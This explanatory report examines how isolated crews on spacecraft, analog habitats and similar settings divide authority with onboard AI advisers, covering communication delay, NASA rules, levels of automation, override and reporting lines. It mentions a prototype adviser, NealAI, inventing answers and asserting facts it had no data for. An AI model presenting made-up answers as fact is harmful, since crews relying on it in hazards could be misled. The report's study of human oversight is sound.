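# Authority and trust between human crews and embedded AI advisers in isolated environments

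## Why isolated crews are given AI advisers, and what the systems do

An embedded AI adviser is an AI system that runs where a crew lives and works, recommends actions to its members, and can keep working without a live link to the outside. Such advisers are meant for crews who cannot always reach an expert in time, such as those in spacecraft, sealed habitats, submarines and polar stations. Space agencies have begun to put early systems similar to these on space stations, and researchers test them in simulated missions on Earth.

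Suppose a life-support alarm goes off during a Mars mission. Carbon dioxide seems to be climbing in the cabin, and the readings fit both a failing fan and a faulty sensor. On the International Space Station (ISS), the crew would immediately discuss the problem with mission control, the outside team that directs and supports them, also called the ground. From Mars, the question may take 22 minutes to reach Earth and the answer another 22 to come back, so the crew could wait 44 minutes even if mission control replied immediately. Until then, they have only their own knowledge, their manuals and any software they brought.

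### What isolation changes

The communication delay depends on the distance between Earth and the crew, so on Mars it grows and shrinks as the two planets move around the Sun. NASA's *Expanding the Human Factors Toolbox* (2025) puts the maximum at 22 minutes one way. For a sample journey, Mavrakis, Law and Shum's *Integrating Human-In-The-Loop AI to Tackle Space Communication Delay Challenges* gives delays of 4 minutes after 90 days of travel and 22 minutes after 480 days. A crew with a question has to plan around the round-trip delay, which is the shortest possible wait for a reply. This is double the one-way delay and doesn't include any time for people on Earth to work out an answer.

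Even much shorter delays do harm. Mavrakis and colleagues cite research on the ISS in which a 50-second delay led to worse task performance, more stress and lower mood. To address this, the astronauts suggested less back-and-forth with the ground and more crew autonomy, meaning more authority and ability to act without mission control.

Contact can also stop altogether. About every two years, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio signals, and NASA expects blackouts of up to three weeks. The agency has never had a real crew out of contact for nearly that long. The Artemis II astronauts lost contact for about 40 minutes when they flew behind the Moon in April 2026.

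Crew size is also a problem. Mission control acts as an extended crew for the ISS, and much of its work would move on board. NASA modelled a nine-month flight to Mars using ISS assumptions and found that it would take more than six people to work the hours that four work on the station. In another NASA model, one crew member inside a Mars habitat took over the essential flight-controller duties during a spacewalk at ISS pace, and the workload was unacceptably high. Nobody can relieve the crew, and they cannot get home quickly. A bad repair to the air system also affects everyone aboard, including those who had no say in it.

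From ISS records, NASA estimated a more than 99 percent chance of at least one dangerous, unforeseen failure during the flight to Mars, counting only failures that act fast and could cause the loss of the crew or the mission. If the crew responded successfully 90, 95 or 98 percent of the time, the estimated chance of losing the crew or the mission stayed above 1 percent, which the agency's risk scale rates as very high. It fell below 0.1 percent only when the crew succeeded 99.985 percent of the time.

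A rough calculation explains that number. If such failures occur independently, a 99 percent chance of at least one implies an average of at least 4.6 per flight, because e^(−4.6) is about 0.01. A crew that handles 98 percent of them correctly then has about a 9 percent chance of getting at least one wrong (1 − e^(−0.02 × 4.6)). At 99.985 percent, the same formula gives about 0.07 percent. Independence is a simplifying assumption made here, but the results agree with NASA's.

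The estimate is an equally good argument for giving the crew help on board and against following that help blindly. An adviser that was right 98 times in 100 would be impressive by most standards, but a crew that simply did what it recommended would still be in the worst band of the scale.

### A year in a simulated Mars habitat

CHAPEA (Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog) is NASA's series of analog missions, in which a crew lives isolated and confined on Earth to simulate a space mission. For the second mission, four volunteers entered a 1,700-square-foot 3D-printed habitat at the Johnson Space Center in Houston on 19 October 2025 and came out on 31 October 2026, after 378 days. According to NASA's *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (2026), they went on simulated Marswalks, operated a rover and a drone, maintained the habitat and grew crops, with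 messages taking up to 22 minutes each way. Some reports, such as Texas Public Radio's *They spent more than a year inside a NASA hangar in Houston* (2026), give the delay as 44 minutes each way. That is almost certainly the round trip, which is how NASA (2024) gave the same number for the first CHAPEA mission.

For about two weeks around the middle of the mission, the crew had no contact at all. NASA's *CHAPEA 2* (2026), a podcast episode built on the crew's recordings, describes in some detail how they made decisions before and during the blackout. On ordinary days, if a question could not wait for an answer, the crew chose a course of action and told mission control what they had chosen. Ellen Ellis, the medical officer, said this was infrequent because the crew could usually clear things up in advance.

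The blackout changed the crew's behaviour. Mission control sent instructions and data ahead of time, and after that the crew expected no direction from anyone. Spacewalks stopped because they were too dangerous. Ross Elder, the commander, said the crew accepted less risk wherever possible, though a life-support failure could still have forced them outside. In the mild breakdown they recount from those weeks, a water pump in the plant-growing system failed and two of them replaced it with a spare.

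Did the mission test an AI adviser? NASA presents it as human research and "not so much a technology demonstration", and the crew had no internet access. Matthew Montgomery, the science officer, listed access to AI or chatbots among the things worth developing for later crews. Elder had programmed a computer to read incoming messages and the state of the radio link aloud, which the others enjoyed, but a machine that reads out the post is not an adviser. What CHAPEA offers, then, is evidence about how people decide when Earth cannot answer, from two crews of four. For a language-model assistant in an analog setting one has to look to smaller trials. Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in Space*, studied one called Harmony over four sessions at the Mars Desert Research Station. (A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text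 in reply.)

Ellis said that a future Mars crew "requires a highly integrated ground team", a lesson that tends to get lost in discussions of autonomy. An onboard adviser fills the gaps between messages but does not replace mission control.

James Spicer, the flight engineer, compared the year to life on a submarine or a boat, where limited supplies and space shape daily decisions. NASA also names Antarctica among the places where it gathers research on isolation. These settings share the confinement, small group and limited supplies of a Mars mission, but not its radio delay. A signal between any two points on Earth takes well under a second, so a submarine or polar crew with a working link can talk with an expert in real time, which a crew on Mars can never do. Most direct evidence on AI advisers comes from spaceflight and from simulated missions with a handful of people. People equipping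 a submarine or polar station have to rely on that evidence, but should rely on it least where a finding depends on the delay.

### The systems that crews have used

CIMON (Crew Interactive Mobile Companion) is the oldest. Airbus built it for the German Aerospace Center (DLR) using IBM's Watson software. It is a five-kilogram plastic sphere about the size of a medicine ball. Astronaut Alexander Gerst first worked with it on the ISS in November 2018, for about 90 minutes. DLR's *International Space Station* (2018) called this a technology experiment. CIMON held spoken conversations and helped with structured tasks, but its answers came from Earth. According to the account reprinted in Space Daily's *Crew assistant CIMON successfully completes first tasks in space* (2018), Watson produced a reply, which software turned into speech and "sent back to the ISS". This early version could not have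 replied with the link down, so it was not an embedded adviser in the strict sense. CIMON has stayed in use as an experiment. It was active on the station again in July 2025, and IBM describes a project that connected it to Int-Ball2, a Japanese robot on board.

China's Wukong AI reached the Tiangong space station on 15 July 2025. It is a large language model that answers the crew's questions and has a store of reference material on spaceflight. The system pairs a model on the station with another on the ground that does deeper analysis. Xinhua's *Tiangong space station taikonauts gain AI support* (2025) describes two crew members asking Wukong for the work schedule the day before a spacewalk in August 2025. Wukong replied with links and guidance. A staff member at the China Astronaut Research and Training Center said that it could also support fault handling, which would be much closer to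 helping a crew respond to an alarm on the way to Mars. However, Xinhua's example shows a reference service, and the praise comes from the crew and the centre responsible for them.

GigaChat, a model made by Russia's largest state-owned bank, Sberbank, flew to the ISS on 27 November 2025. Cosmonaut Sergey Kud-Sverchkov said in April that the model runs independently of servers on the ground (ABC Color, *La EEI utiliza por primera vez tecnologías de inteligencia artificial autónoma*, 2026). It turns what the cosmonauts say into notes, records of communication sessions, messages to Earth and reports. By late July the developers were still training and testing the system, and Воробьева (2026) reports in *Российский космонавт рассказал о сложностях обучения ИИ для работы на МКС* that technical jargon, a mixture of Russian and English, and constant background noise of about 60 decibels made the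 speech hard to recognise.

The head of Roscosmos, the Russian space corporation, had already said in January that GigaChat made experiments on the station about 20 percent simpler. TASS's *Баканов* (2026) reports the figure without explaining how it was measured, so it is best read as an impression. On 28 November 2026 Roscosmos announced that it would widen GigaChat's range of tasks. According to Sputnik's *Use of AI at International Space Station to Be Expanded* (2026), GigaChat is now used to prepare and process the crew's reports, and the plan is for it to operate at full scale "as an offline AI assistant". Vedomosti's *«Роскосмос» расширит применение искусственного интеллекта на МКС* (2026) reports that the head of Roscosmos also expects the future Russian station to be highly automated, in effect a "drone station". That ambition is for a different station and is little evidence of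 what GigaChat may do on the current one.

NealAI is the system with the fullest public record, though it was a prototype and served for a single experiment. In July 2025 NASA astronaut Jonny Kim, on the ISS, commanded four robots in a mock Martian landscape at a DLR site in Germany. Kim could type questions to NealAI about the robots, the screen in front of him or the day's goals. Knestel, Mayershofer and colleagues, in *NealAI*, set out how it arrived at an answer:

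1. A language model sorted the question into one of five classes, such as "mission protocol" or "specific robot action".
2. The program fetched the text belonging to that class. For a robot action, it looked up whether the robot could carry out the action at that moment. If the humanoid robot could not, planning software worked out which steps had to come first.
3. The model wrote a reply from the fetched text, and a further pass blocked replies that strayed from the mission.

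NealAI explained the commands that Kim gave the robot. For example, when Kim asked how to pick up a sample container, NealAI replied that Kim should first have the robot locate the handover station and then send it there, after which the pick-up command should become available.

NealAI ran on computers next to the robots, on Earth, so the test did not show an adviser working on board a spacecraft. An expert from the development team judged 387 answers from tests without the astronaut and found 76 percent of them correct. In Kim's session, NealAI made mistakes that a crew would find hard to spot. It named one robot as the fastest although it had no data on speed, yet when asked directly how fast that robot was, it correctly replied that it did not have the information. It also made up an answer to a question about realigning the overlays on the screen. Kim rated its knowledge of the mission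 3 on a scale from 0 to 6, but that is one person's rating, and Knestel and colleagues call for a study with more users.

All four systems inform, remind or write, and none gives the crew orders or runs the station. Tools that come closer to giving real advice are in development, including NASA's Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, for medical problems, and Daphne-AT, a research system for diagnosing spacecraft faults.

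### Authority, responsibility, trust and reliance

Once a system recommends an action, four things that everyday speech treats as one must be distinguished. In the carbon dioxide alarm example, suppose an onboard adviser recommends shutting down the main fan and starting the spare. The commander agrees, and the flight engineer throws the switch.

The commander has **decision authority**, the recognised right to make a decision and have it carried out. **Responsibility** is being answerable for the outcome of a decision, whoever or whatever carried it out. If the sensor was faulty and the spare fan burns out needlessly, the commander has to answer for the decision, even though the software made the diagnosis and the engineer operated the switch.

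**Trust** is an attitude, the expectation that the adviser will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. **Reliance** is the behaviour of acting on the adviser's output. People often have one without the other. The engineer may think poorly of the adviser but follow it because the air is getting worse and nobody has a better idea, or think highly of it but still test the sensor first on a quiet day. Asking people how much they trust a system therefore does not show whether they will rely on it in an emergency.

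A crew needs **calibrated trust**, which is trust that matches how reliable the adviser is at the task in hand. Reliability can vary a good deal between tasks, even within one system. In the tests by Knestel and colleagues, NealAI picked the right source of information for 89 percent of questions about the mission protocol but only 71 percent of questions about steering the robots by hand. When it picked the wrong source for a question about the operator's screen, only 5 percent of its answers were correct. An astronaut who went by the overall figure of 76 percent would trust it too much on some questions and too little on others. Too much trust leads to over-reliance, which means following the adviser when it is wrong or when nobody has checked it, and too little leads to disuse, which means ignoring it when it would have helped.

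To calibrate its trust in an adviser, a crew also needs to know how often the adviser is wrong. NealAI's error rates are public for each class, but the public accounts of Wukong AI and GigaChat give none. This is a minor problem while GigaChat drafts reports that a cosmonaut can read before sending, but it would become serious if either system began to diagnose faults.

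## Deciding who holds authority: the commander, mission control and the AI

Spacecraft already have a chain of command, and an AI adviser has to fit into it. The people who wrote the rules did not have AI in mind, but the rules still settle some questions about the adviser's authority.

### What the existing rules settle

US federal regulations give the commander of a NASA mission "absolute authority to take whatever action is in his/her discretion necessary" to maintain order, keep everyone on board safe and protect the spacecraft (14 CFR 1214.7). The commander may use physical force. This authority lasts from launch until landing on Earth, including any time on another world, so it would cover a whole Mars mission. It does not cover missions to the International Space Station or commercially licensed flights.

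The commander's "absolute" authority has limits. Except in an emergency or when NASA has arranged otherwise, the commander is responsible during flight to the flight director, who leads mission control. Before each flight, NASA also ranks the other crew members in the order in which they would take over.

The succession rule could delay a change of command on a distant crew, because the NASA Administrator or a designee must first decide that the commander can no longer do the job. A Mars crew with a delirious commander might wait 44 minutes for that decision, or up to three weeks during a blackout. NASA could avoid the delay by naming someone on board as the designee before launch. An AI adviser could supply medical readings for the decision, but nothing in the regulation suggests that it could make the decision itself.

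The International Space Station's code of conduct, which the partner agencies agreed and which appears in the US Code of Federal Regulations, makes the commander the highest authority among the crew in orbit. The commander still works under the flight director on the ground and within the Flight Rules, which the agencies decide before the mission. Commanders may change the crew's daily routine on their own authority to deal with contingencies, urgent safety work or critical flight operations. Otherwise they carry out the mission as the flight director directs. Crew members need the flight director's permission to alter or remove station equipment, unless someone's immediate safety depends on it.

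This arrangement assumes that a flight director directs operations in real time, around the clock, which nobody on Earth can do for a crew on Mars. The regulation for other NASA missions suits such a crew better because it makes an exception for emergencies, but it does not define an emergency. An agency that sends people to Mars would need to define the term, or the commander and the flight director may disagree about which of them was in charge.

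Neither text mentions an AI adviser, but both would give it little authority. The commander of a NASA mission has to be a trained astronaut, and succession passes from one crew member to another, so an adviser cannot inherit command even if everyone aboard is unconscious. The adviser is legally a piece of equipment, and the commander's authority extends to all the mission's "spaceflight elements, payloads, and activities". That authority would include the power to restrict the adviser or switch it off. The adviser's recommendation would not override the commander's orders or, on the station, replace the flight director's permission to take a fan apart.

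However, people may decide something in advance and let a machine carry it out. The Flight Rules already do the first part, setting out decisions before the mission to reduce discussion during it.

Submarines and polar stations have their own chains of command, and these American rules do not bind them. Whoever installs an adviser there should first find out who takes over from the person in charge and which decisions need permission from outside.

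### What NASA requires of automation

Before NASA lets people fly in a spacecraft, it has to certify the craft as safe enough, a process called human-rating. NASA-STD-8719.29 (NASA, 2023) sets out the technical requirements. NASA approved this first version on 12 December 2023, and it is still current, although its cover carries leftover draft wording. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets out closely related requirements for deep-space systems other than the Orion capsule, the Space Launch System rocket and their ground equipment. Its current version, revision B, took effect on 21 May 2024.

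Three of the requirements bear directly on an AI.

The first requirement is that a crewed system "shall provide the capability for autonomous operation of system and subsystem functions" whose loss "would result in a catastrophic event" (4.3.9). Autonomous here means independent of Earth, so a function the crew runs by hand can qualify. Bayt's wording, "autonomous-from-Earth", removes the ambiguity. Bayt also allows an exception for slow hazards when the crew has a vehicle to return home in. The exception helps near the Moon, but much less on Mars, where the trip home takes months.

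*Autonomous Operation*, a page of guidance in NASA's software handbook, goes further than the standard. If the link fails, or nobody fit to act is aboard, the spacecraft must be able to put its critical functions into a safe state by itself. This is the clearest support in NASA's texts for letting a machine act when no human is in control.

NASA requires that the crew be able to "manually override higher level software control and automation", including automated aborts, but only when "the transition to manual control of the system will not cause a catastrophic event" (4.4.2).

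The crew must be able to "manually control the flight path and attitude of their spacecraft" (4.5.1), except during the climb through the atmosphere, when the structure tolerates so little deviation that steering by hand gains nothing. NASA explains that restricting the crew to options offered by the automated guidance "is not a valid implementation of manual control". An adviser that shows three buttons and leaves no other way to fly would therefore fail the requirement. The requirement concerns flying, but the reasoning applies equally to an air system.

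Software that only recommends actions may still fall under these rules. NASA counts software as critical if its behaviour could lead to a catastrophic event or an abort, and it includes erroneous outputs in hazardous behaviour. If a crew usually does what the adviser recommends, it is likely to carry out a wrong recommendation too, even though a person operates the valve. It would be safer to treat such an adviser as critical from the start.

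The override also has to work when the software fails. Bayt warns of common-mode failures, in which one unexpected condition makes every copy of a program fail at once. A stop button on the adviser's own screen is little help if the adviser has frozen, so the crew needs a switch that works without it.

NASA moved the 2023 requirements unchanged from an older procedure, NPR 8705.2C, which still governs the certification process. NASA's list of directives shows what appears to be an expiry date of 10 July 2025 for that procedure, so anyone who has to comply should check for a successor.

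### Five levels of action

Engineers have long used scales to describe how much a machine does by itself. A scale with five levels is enough here. The example is again the carbon dioxide alarm, with a main fan that may be failing and a spare ready to start.

1. Inform: the AI reports that carbon dioxide is rising and that the fan and sensor readings disagree. The crew works out what to do.
2. Recommend: the AI proposes starting the spare fan. The crew can accept, refuse or look for another answer, and carries out the step itself.
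3. Act after approval: the AI prepares the command and sends it when someone confirms. If nobody responds, nothing happens.
4. Act unless vetoed: the AI announces that it will start the spare fan in 60 seconds. If nobody responds, the fan starts.
5. Act and report: the AI starts the fan and tells the crew afterwards. All they can do is reverse it.

The biggest step is from approval, where the AI waits for the crew's consent, to veto, where it acts unless the crew objects. Under a veto rule, the AI could start a spare fan while the crew slept, without anyone having agreed to it. The choice between the two should depend on whether a needless action or a missed one would be worse. Starting a spare fan needlessly uses some electricity and adds some wear, so a veto is reasonable. Venting cabin air needlessly is more serious, so the AI should need approval first.

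A veto is also only as useful as the crew's chance of using it. Sixty seconds is plenty for an engineer sitting at the panel, but if the crew is asleep at three in the morning, it is practically the same as letting the AI act without asking.

An embedded adviser, in the strict sense, only makes recommendations. Once it sends commands, it is also a controller, and the crew should grant that power separately for each type of action. The same program might adjust the cabin temperature without approval, need approval to change the air system, and have no access to the engines.

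### Authority can be delegated, responsibility cannot

The station code lets other crew members hold authority over particular equipment or tasks, but the commander remains "ultimately responsible, and solely accountable" to the flight director. So a commander who leaves the air system to the engineer is already accountable for someone else's decisions. But the engineer can explain those decisions, faces discipline for bad ones, and depends on the same air supply.

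When the AI acts alone, the commander is responsible for an action they did not choose, may have slept through and perhaps cannot reconstruct. Requiring the commander's approval only partly solves this problem. A commander who confirms twenty commands an hour, without time to examine any of them, is responsible for the decisions but has hardly any control over them.

A written standing order would help investigators work out who was responsible for what. It would name the action, the conditions that trigger it, its limits, the person who approved it and the date it lapses. The approver would answer for the rule, the commander for leaving it in force, and the developers for whether the software follows it. Under the station code, the commander would still be accountable for the outcome.

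The commander also needs the power to suspend the order. If only mission control can withdraw it, the commander is answering for something outside their authority. (What the crew should do when the ground and the AI give conflicting instructions is a matter for the reporting lines.)

### What astronauts prefer

Anderson (2026), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, surveyed people who would work under these arrangements. The survey went to 73 people in NASA's astronaut office and 50 in its analog astronaut office, who take part in simulated missions. Twenty-seven people started it in June and July 2025, and 25 finished. Of the 27, 17 were analog astronauts and eight had flown in space.

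No respondents preferred a fully autonomous AI. About 59 percent favoured collaboration between human and AI, and 52 percent favoured human decisions with AI as a tool (respondents could evidently choose both, since the shares total more than 100 percent). Nearly everyone wanted humans to be able to override the AI at all times. Most were uncomfortable with AI making critical decisions without human involvement, though they would accept more risk from it in scientific experiments than in life support or navigation.

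Across the scenarios, however, the respondents most often chose an "Assistant" that executes commands under supervision. This role is closest to acting after approval, a level above recommending.

Anderson gives a margin of error of about 17.6 percentage points, at 95 percent confidence. The calculation assumes an evenly split answer and corrects for the small population:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) × √((123 − 25) / (123 − 1)) ≈ 0.176

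An answer that half of the respondents chose could therefore have the support of about a third to two thirds of the whole group. Even the unanimous result is uncertain. If 11 of the 123 favoured full autonomy, a random draw of 27 people would miss all of them about 6 percent of the time. The actual sample was not random, because people chose whether to answer, and the margin of error does not account for any bias this introduced. Anderson acknowledges that those with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond.

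Even a larger survey would have measured only preferences. It would not show whether astronauts who insist on an override would notice in time that they need it, or whether using it would help. People who want an override in general might also choose differently if switching to manual control could itself cause a disaster, which is the case that NASA's requirement leaves out.

The answers on reliability show the same difficulty. In one scenario, 92 percent of respondents wanted an AI that is error-free at least 99 percent of the time. But a crew on the way to Mars that simply followed an adviser with a 1 percent error rate would still be in NASA's worst risk band.

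The written comments are more revealing than the percentages. One respondent repeated an old IBM maxim that a computer cannot be held accountable and therefore cannot make a decision. The premise is right, but the conclusion follows only if no person can answer for the decision instead, and under a standing order someone can. Another respondent would be more comfortable with an AI that had been shown to outperform humans, even if it could not explain every decision. A third, who had recently joined an AI company, wrote that their answers depended on whether the AI could cause permanent damage, injury or death faster than a person could prevent it. They argued that the crew can tolerate a higher risk of failure if someone can intervene in time.

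### An authority table for four situations

That last comment suggests a practical way to divide authority. Bayt calls the time between a hazard's appearance and its consequences the "time to effect". If this is longer than the round-trip delay plus the time mission control needs to think, the commander can consult the ground. If it is shorter but someone aboard still has time to notice, understand and act, the crew has to decide alone. If even the crew is too slow, only a machine that already has permission to act can help.

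The table applies this to the four scenarios in Anderson's survey. It is a proposal, not NASA policy. Anderson's life-support scenario combined cabin settings with food and water rationing. These call for different answers, so they have separate rows.

| Situation | Who decides | What the AI may do alone | What the crew can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin temperature, humidity and pressure | The commander sets limits, after consulting mission control | Adjust temperature and humidity within the limits and report it; only recommend changes to the pressure setting | Temperature and humidity, within hours; not the loss of vented air |
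| Food and water rations | The commander, after consulting mission control | Count stocks and recommend a plan | The plan, but not supplies already used or damage to health |
| Routine checks of propellant, trajectory and equipment | The crew member in charge of the equipment | Run the checks and report; no repairs and no engine burns | A check changes nothing, but a missed fault can grow |
| Failed carbon dioxide scrubber, backup working | The commander, with advice from mission control if the backup gives enough time | Read sensors and run tests that cannot affect the backup; ask before any repair step | Most settings; perhaps not the removal or cutting of a part |
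| Hull breach | The commander and mission control, in advance, for the first response; the commander on the spot for everything after it | Sound the alarm, shut valves that vent air overboard and stop ventilation between compartments | Valves and fans; not the loss of air |

Rationing is the clearest case for limiting the AI to recommendations, because the decision can wait for a reply from Earth and involves judging who should bear the hardship. Anderson warns that an automated system might put the mission's objectives above the health of individual crew members. The crew can at least argue with a commander who does the same.

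The danger with the scrubber comes from repairing it. While the backup works, the crew has clean air and time to fix the failed unit. A wrong command that also stopped the backup would make the problem urgent, so the AI should not be free to run tests that come close to risking this. On the station, the crew would also need the flight director's permission to take the failed unit apart.

Routine checks by an AI are mostly harmless. If the AI wrongly reports that a propellant tank is healthy, the report changes nothing on the ship, but it may stop someone from inspecting the tank.

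### Can a human always decide?

In Anderson's last scenario, a micrometeorite punctures the hull, air escapes rapidly and the crew could suffocate. This is the hardest test of the principle that a human always decides, and whether the principle holds depends on the size of the hole.

A rough calculation shows how much. Air rushes out of a hole into vacuum at about the speed of sound, and the time until the cabin has lost half its pressure is roughly

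t ≈ 0.693 × V / (200 × A)

where V is the volume of the cabin in cubic metres, A is the area of the hole in square metres, and 200 metres per second is a constant for air at room temperature. The formula assumes a clean round hole and no fresh air from the tanks. Half of sea-level pressure is about what a climber meets at 5,500 metres, where people who have not acclimatised soon think poorly.

In a cabin of 100 cubic metres, a hole one centimetre across gives the crew about 74 minutes. They can search for the leak and discuss it, and they might even get a reply from Earth, 22 light-minutes away, though mission control would have little time to consider it. A five-centimetre hole gives them about three minutes, which is enough for a trained crew that is awake and knows the drill. A ten-centimetre hole gives them 44 seconds, and they need some of that to wake up and more to work out what the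 alarm means.

A rule that a person must approve every action could therefore kill everyone when the hole is large, though it would do little harm when the hole is small. NASA has long accepted this argument for launches. Its 2023 standard requires a crewed system to monitor the rocket during ascent and automatically start an abort when it detects an impending catastrophic failure, because there is no time to ask for approval. The crew and mission control must also be able to start an abort, since NASA expects them to have more data than the automatic system.

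The same arrangement would work for a breach. The commander and mission control decide months in advance what should happen if the pressure falls faster than a set rate, and they test the response with the crew. In a breach, the machine carries out that response, but humans have still made the decision and had time to think about it.

Nobody can foresee every breach. A sensor might fail and report one that does not exist, or a crew member might be on the wrong side of a hatch. The proposal in the table therefore leaves the decision to seal a hatch to people. Closing a valve by mistake is a nuisance, but sealing a hatch can kill someone, and a pressure reading cannot determine whether that is justified. Requiring two separate sensors to agree would reduce false alarms, and the crew should be able to stop the response unless stopping it would be more dangerous.

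There is also no reason for a language model to trigger the response to a leak. A pressure sensor and a fixed rule are faster, and engineers can test them far more thoroughly. The adviser is more useful a few seconds later, when it can help locate the leak and list the compartments the crew could give up.

This limits what the survey's demand for a permanent override can mean in practice. A 2025 presentation at INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, likewise held that human override should always be possible and be the "final say". For the large hole, an override would come too late to affect the first 44 seconds. The crew can still approve the rule beforehand and take over as soon as they are able.

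### Capability and permission

In the Science News article *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, Tremper (2026) argues that AI is not yet intelligent enough to handle the unknowns of space travel and keep people safe the way it does in science fiction.

Machines already make many decisions in space without human approval. *Space AI* (Wang, 2025) cites NASA's Mars rovers, which assess hazards and steer across rough ground by themselves because the communication delay rules out driving them from Earth. Large satellite constellations such as Starlink increasingly rely on automated collision avoidance, and Falcon 9 boosters land under their own control. Each of these is a bounded task that engineers can define and rehearse. None of the machines carries a crew, so a mistake risks only hardware. These examples show that autonomy works in space, but they don't refute Tremper, who is writing about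 the unknown.

The argument that AI is not intelligent enough to hold authority is likely to weaken, because models are improving quickly. NealAI's errors in July 2025 are weak evidence of what a current model would get wrong. A stronger reason for caution is that, as NASA notes in its human-rating standard, it is very difficult to prove that complex software has no hazardous behaviour. This difficulty remains however capable the model is, because a model that accepts any question in any wording has more possible inputs than anyone can test.

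Narrow permissions avoid part of this problem. Testers cannot check everything a model might do, but they can thoroughly check whether it keeps the cabin temperature between two limits, and separate software can block any command outside them. UC Davis' *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations* describes a similar design for spacewalks, which divides the work among several AI agents modelled on mission control roles. Each agent "operates within defined constraints and authority".

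The AI's authority can then grow one task at a time, as evidence for each task comes in, but it should also be possible to withdraw it. One of Anderson's respondents wanted the AI on a spacecraft "frozen" so that engineers could run simulations on an identical copy on the ground. On a long mission, the crew may well want a better model released after launch. If they install it, every permission to act should lapse until someone has repeated the tests on the new version, even those the old version had held for months without trouble.

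## Setting reporting lines: whom the AI answers to and what it passes on

An adviser's **reporting line** sets out who instructs it, who receives its information and who may change it. If mission control sends a better model when the crew is halfway to Mars, for example, someone has to decide whether to install it and who may read what the crew typed into the old one. The rules on authority don't settle these questions. A commander can have the right to overrule an adviser without knowing that it sends mission control a daily summary of the crew's arguments.

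A harder case would be if, four months into the flight, the commander is sleeping four hours a night and has twice misread a pressure gauge. The adviser has the sleep data and a record of both mistakes. What people decided before launch determines whether it alerts the commander, the rest of the crew, mission control or nobody.

### Three possible arrangements

The adviser could answer to the commander, to mission control or to the whole crew. The table shows each arrangement in its simplest form, though a real mission could mix them.

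| | Answers to the commander | Answers to mission control | Answers to the whole crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets its goals | The commander, within the mission plan | The flight director | The crew by agreement, within the mission plan |
| Who may change its instructions | The commander | Mission control, by remote command | A majority of the crew |
| Who may change its software | Mission control supplies updates; the commander accepts or refuses them | Mission control, with or without the crew's consent | Mission control supplies updates; the crew votes on them |
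| Who sees its logs | The commander, and anyone the commander allows | Mission control; the crew sees what mission control allows | Every crew member; mission control sees what the crew agrees to send |
| If the commander is incapacitated | Control passes to the next in command | Nothing changes | The others carry on |
| If the commander is the concern | Only the commander hears of it | Mission control hears of it, after the delay | Everyone aboard hears of it, including the commander |

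Having the AI answer to the commander fits the existing chain of command best. The space station's code of conduct, in the Code of Federal Regulations, already requires the commander to keep the flight director fully and accurately informed, so news of the crew reaches Earth through a person who can explain it. But a sleepless commander can ignore the AI's alert and tell nobody. The commander may also fall unconscious when nobody else has the password.

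Space agencies already run robots from the ground. Mavrakis and colleagues describe how planners on Earth set the goals for AutoNav, the software that steers NASA's Mars rovers, and validate the updates it sends back. But a rover has no crew aboard whose privacy its reports could invade, or who might be repairing it while a message is on its way.

That second difference caused trouble in NEEMO 16, a NASA simulation in an undersea habitat. *Assessing the Impact of Communication Delay on Behavioral Health and Performance*, by Palinkas, Chou and colleagues, describes three urgent, unfamiliar tasks that the crew carried out with no communication delay and with delays of 5 and 10 minutes each way. Mission control based its answers on old observations and did not account for what the crew had done since. In a simulated lionfish sting, the delay put the patient's safety at risk. The crew felt that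 a 5-minute delay was practically the same as having no contact. A remote change to an adviser's instructions could go wrong in the same way. For example, mission control might block the adviser from recommending the spare fan an hour after the engineer had repaired it. An adviser that took instructions only from Earth would have nobody to instruct it during a three-week blackout.

The case for having the AI answer to the whole crew draws on research into shared leadership. Lungeanu, DeChurch and colleagues (2025), in *Leading the Crew to Mars*, argue that deep-space crews may benefit from shared leadership because they will have so much autonomy. The eleven experts interviewed for *Leadership for long-duration space missions* (2016) supported sharing leadership according to expertise. Neither work is about software, and sharing leadership by expertise is different from putting everything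 to a vote, which can leave a crew of four evenly split.

A majority can also turn against one crew member. *Crew Tension during a Space Station Simulation* (2001) describes three people who spent 135 days in a Moscow mock-up of the Mir space station. They competed over leadership at the start, grew hostile to mission control around the middle and were in open conflict by the final weeks, when one of them was socially excluded. If the crew had had an AI adviser under majority control, the other two could have read everything the excluded member had asked it.

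On the space station, questions about how the commander uses their authority go to the flight director "as soon as practicable". A crew on Mars could not count on an answer in time, so it also needs someone on board to turn to.

A mixed arrangement avoids the worst of these failures. The commander gives the adviser its day-to-day instructions, and every crew member can read its technical logs. Mission control supplies new software, but the commander must accept it. An alert about the commander goes to the commander and one other named person at the same time. The commander can then explain a false alert, such as one caused by a sleep tracker that went unworn for a week, but cannot hide an accurate one.

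### Tension between crews and mission control

On Earth, people who distrust their employer's software can complain to an outsider, use their own phone or go home. An isolated crew may live within range of the adviser's microphones for years and have no other expert to ask. The people who supply and maintain the adviser are also the ones such crews most often report conflict with.

The longest simulation to measure conflict within a crew and with mission control was Mars-500, in which six men lived in a sealed facility in Moscow for 520 days from June 2010. For *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (2014), Basner, Dinges and colleagues asked each man in a weekly questionnaire whether he had had a conflict with a crewmate or with mission control. The 444 completed questionnaires recorded 41 conflicts with mission control and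 eight within the crew. Conflicts with mission control peaked at six in the 30 days around the simulated landing, about twice the earlier monthly rate.

The five-to-one ratio depends mostly on two men, who reported 85 percent of all the conflicts. The one who reported the most had scored lowest, before the mission, on a test of how favorably people present themselves, so the others may have had conflicts they didn't report. It is also easier to report a quarrel with someone in another building than one with a crewmate.

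The psychiatrist Nick Kanas tested a related idea called displacement, in which people direct their anger at a safer target than its real cause. *Psychosocial issues in space* (Kanas, Salnitskiy and colleagues, 2001) used weekly questionnaires from 13 astronauts and cosmonauts and 58 mission control staff during the joint American and Russian missions to Mir. It found strong evidence that crews displaced tension onto mission control, which in turn displaced it onto management. The encyclopaedia article *Psychological and sociological effects of spaceflight* reports similar findings from a later study of 17 space travellers and 128 ground staff on the space station programme. However, questionnaires cannot easily separate misplaced blame from fair complaint, since crews have good reason to be annoyed when mission control answers late and on old information.

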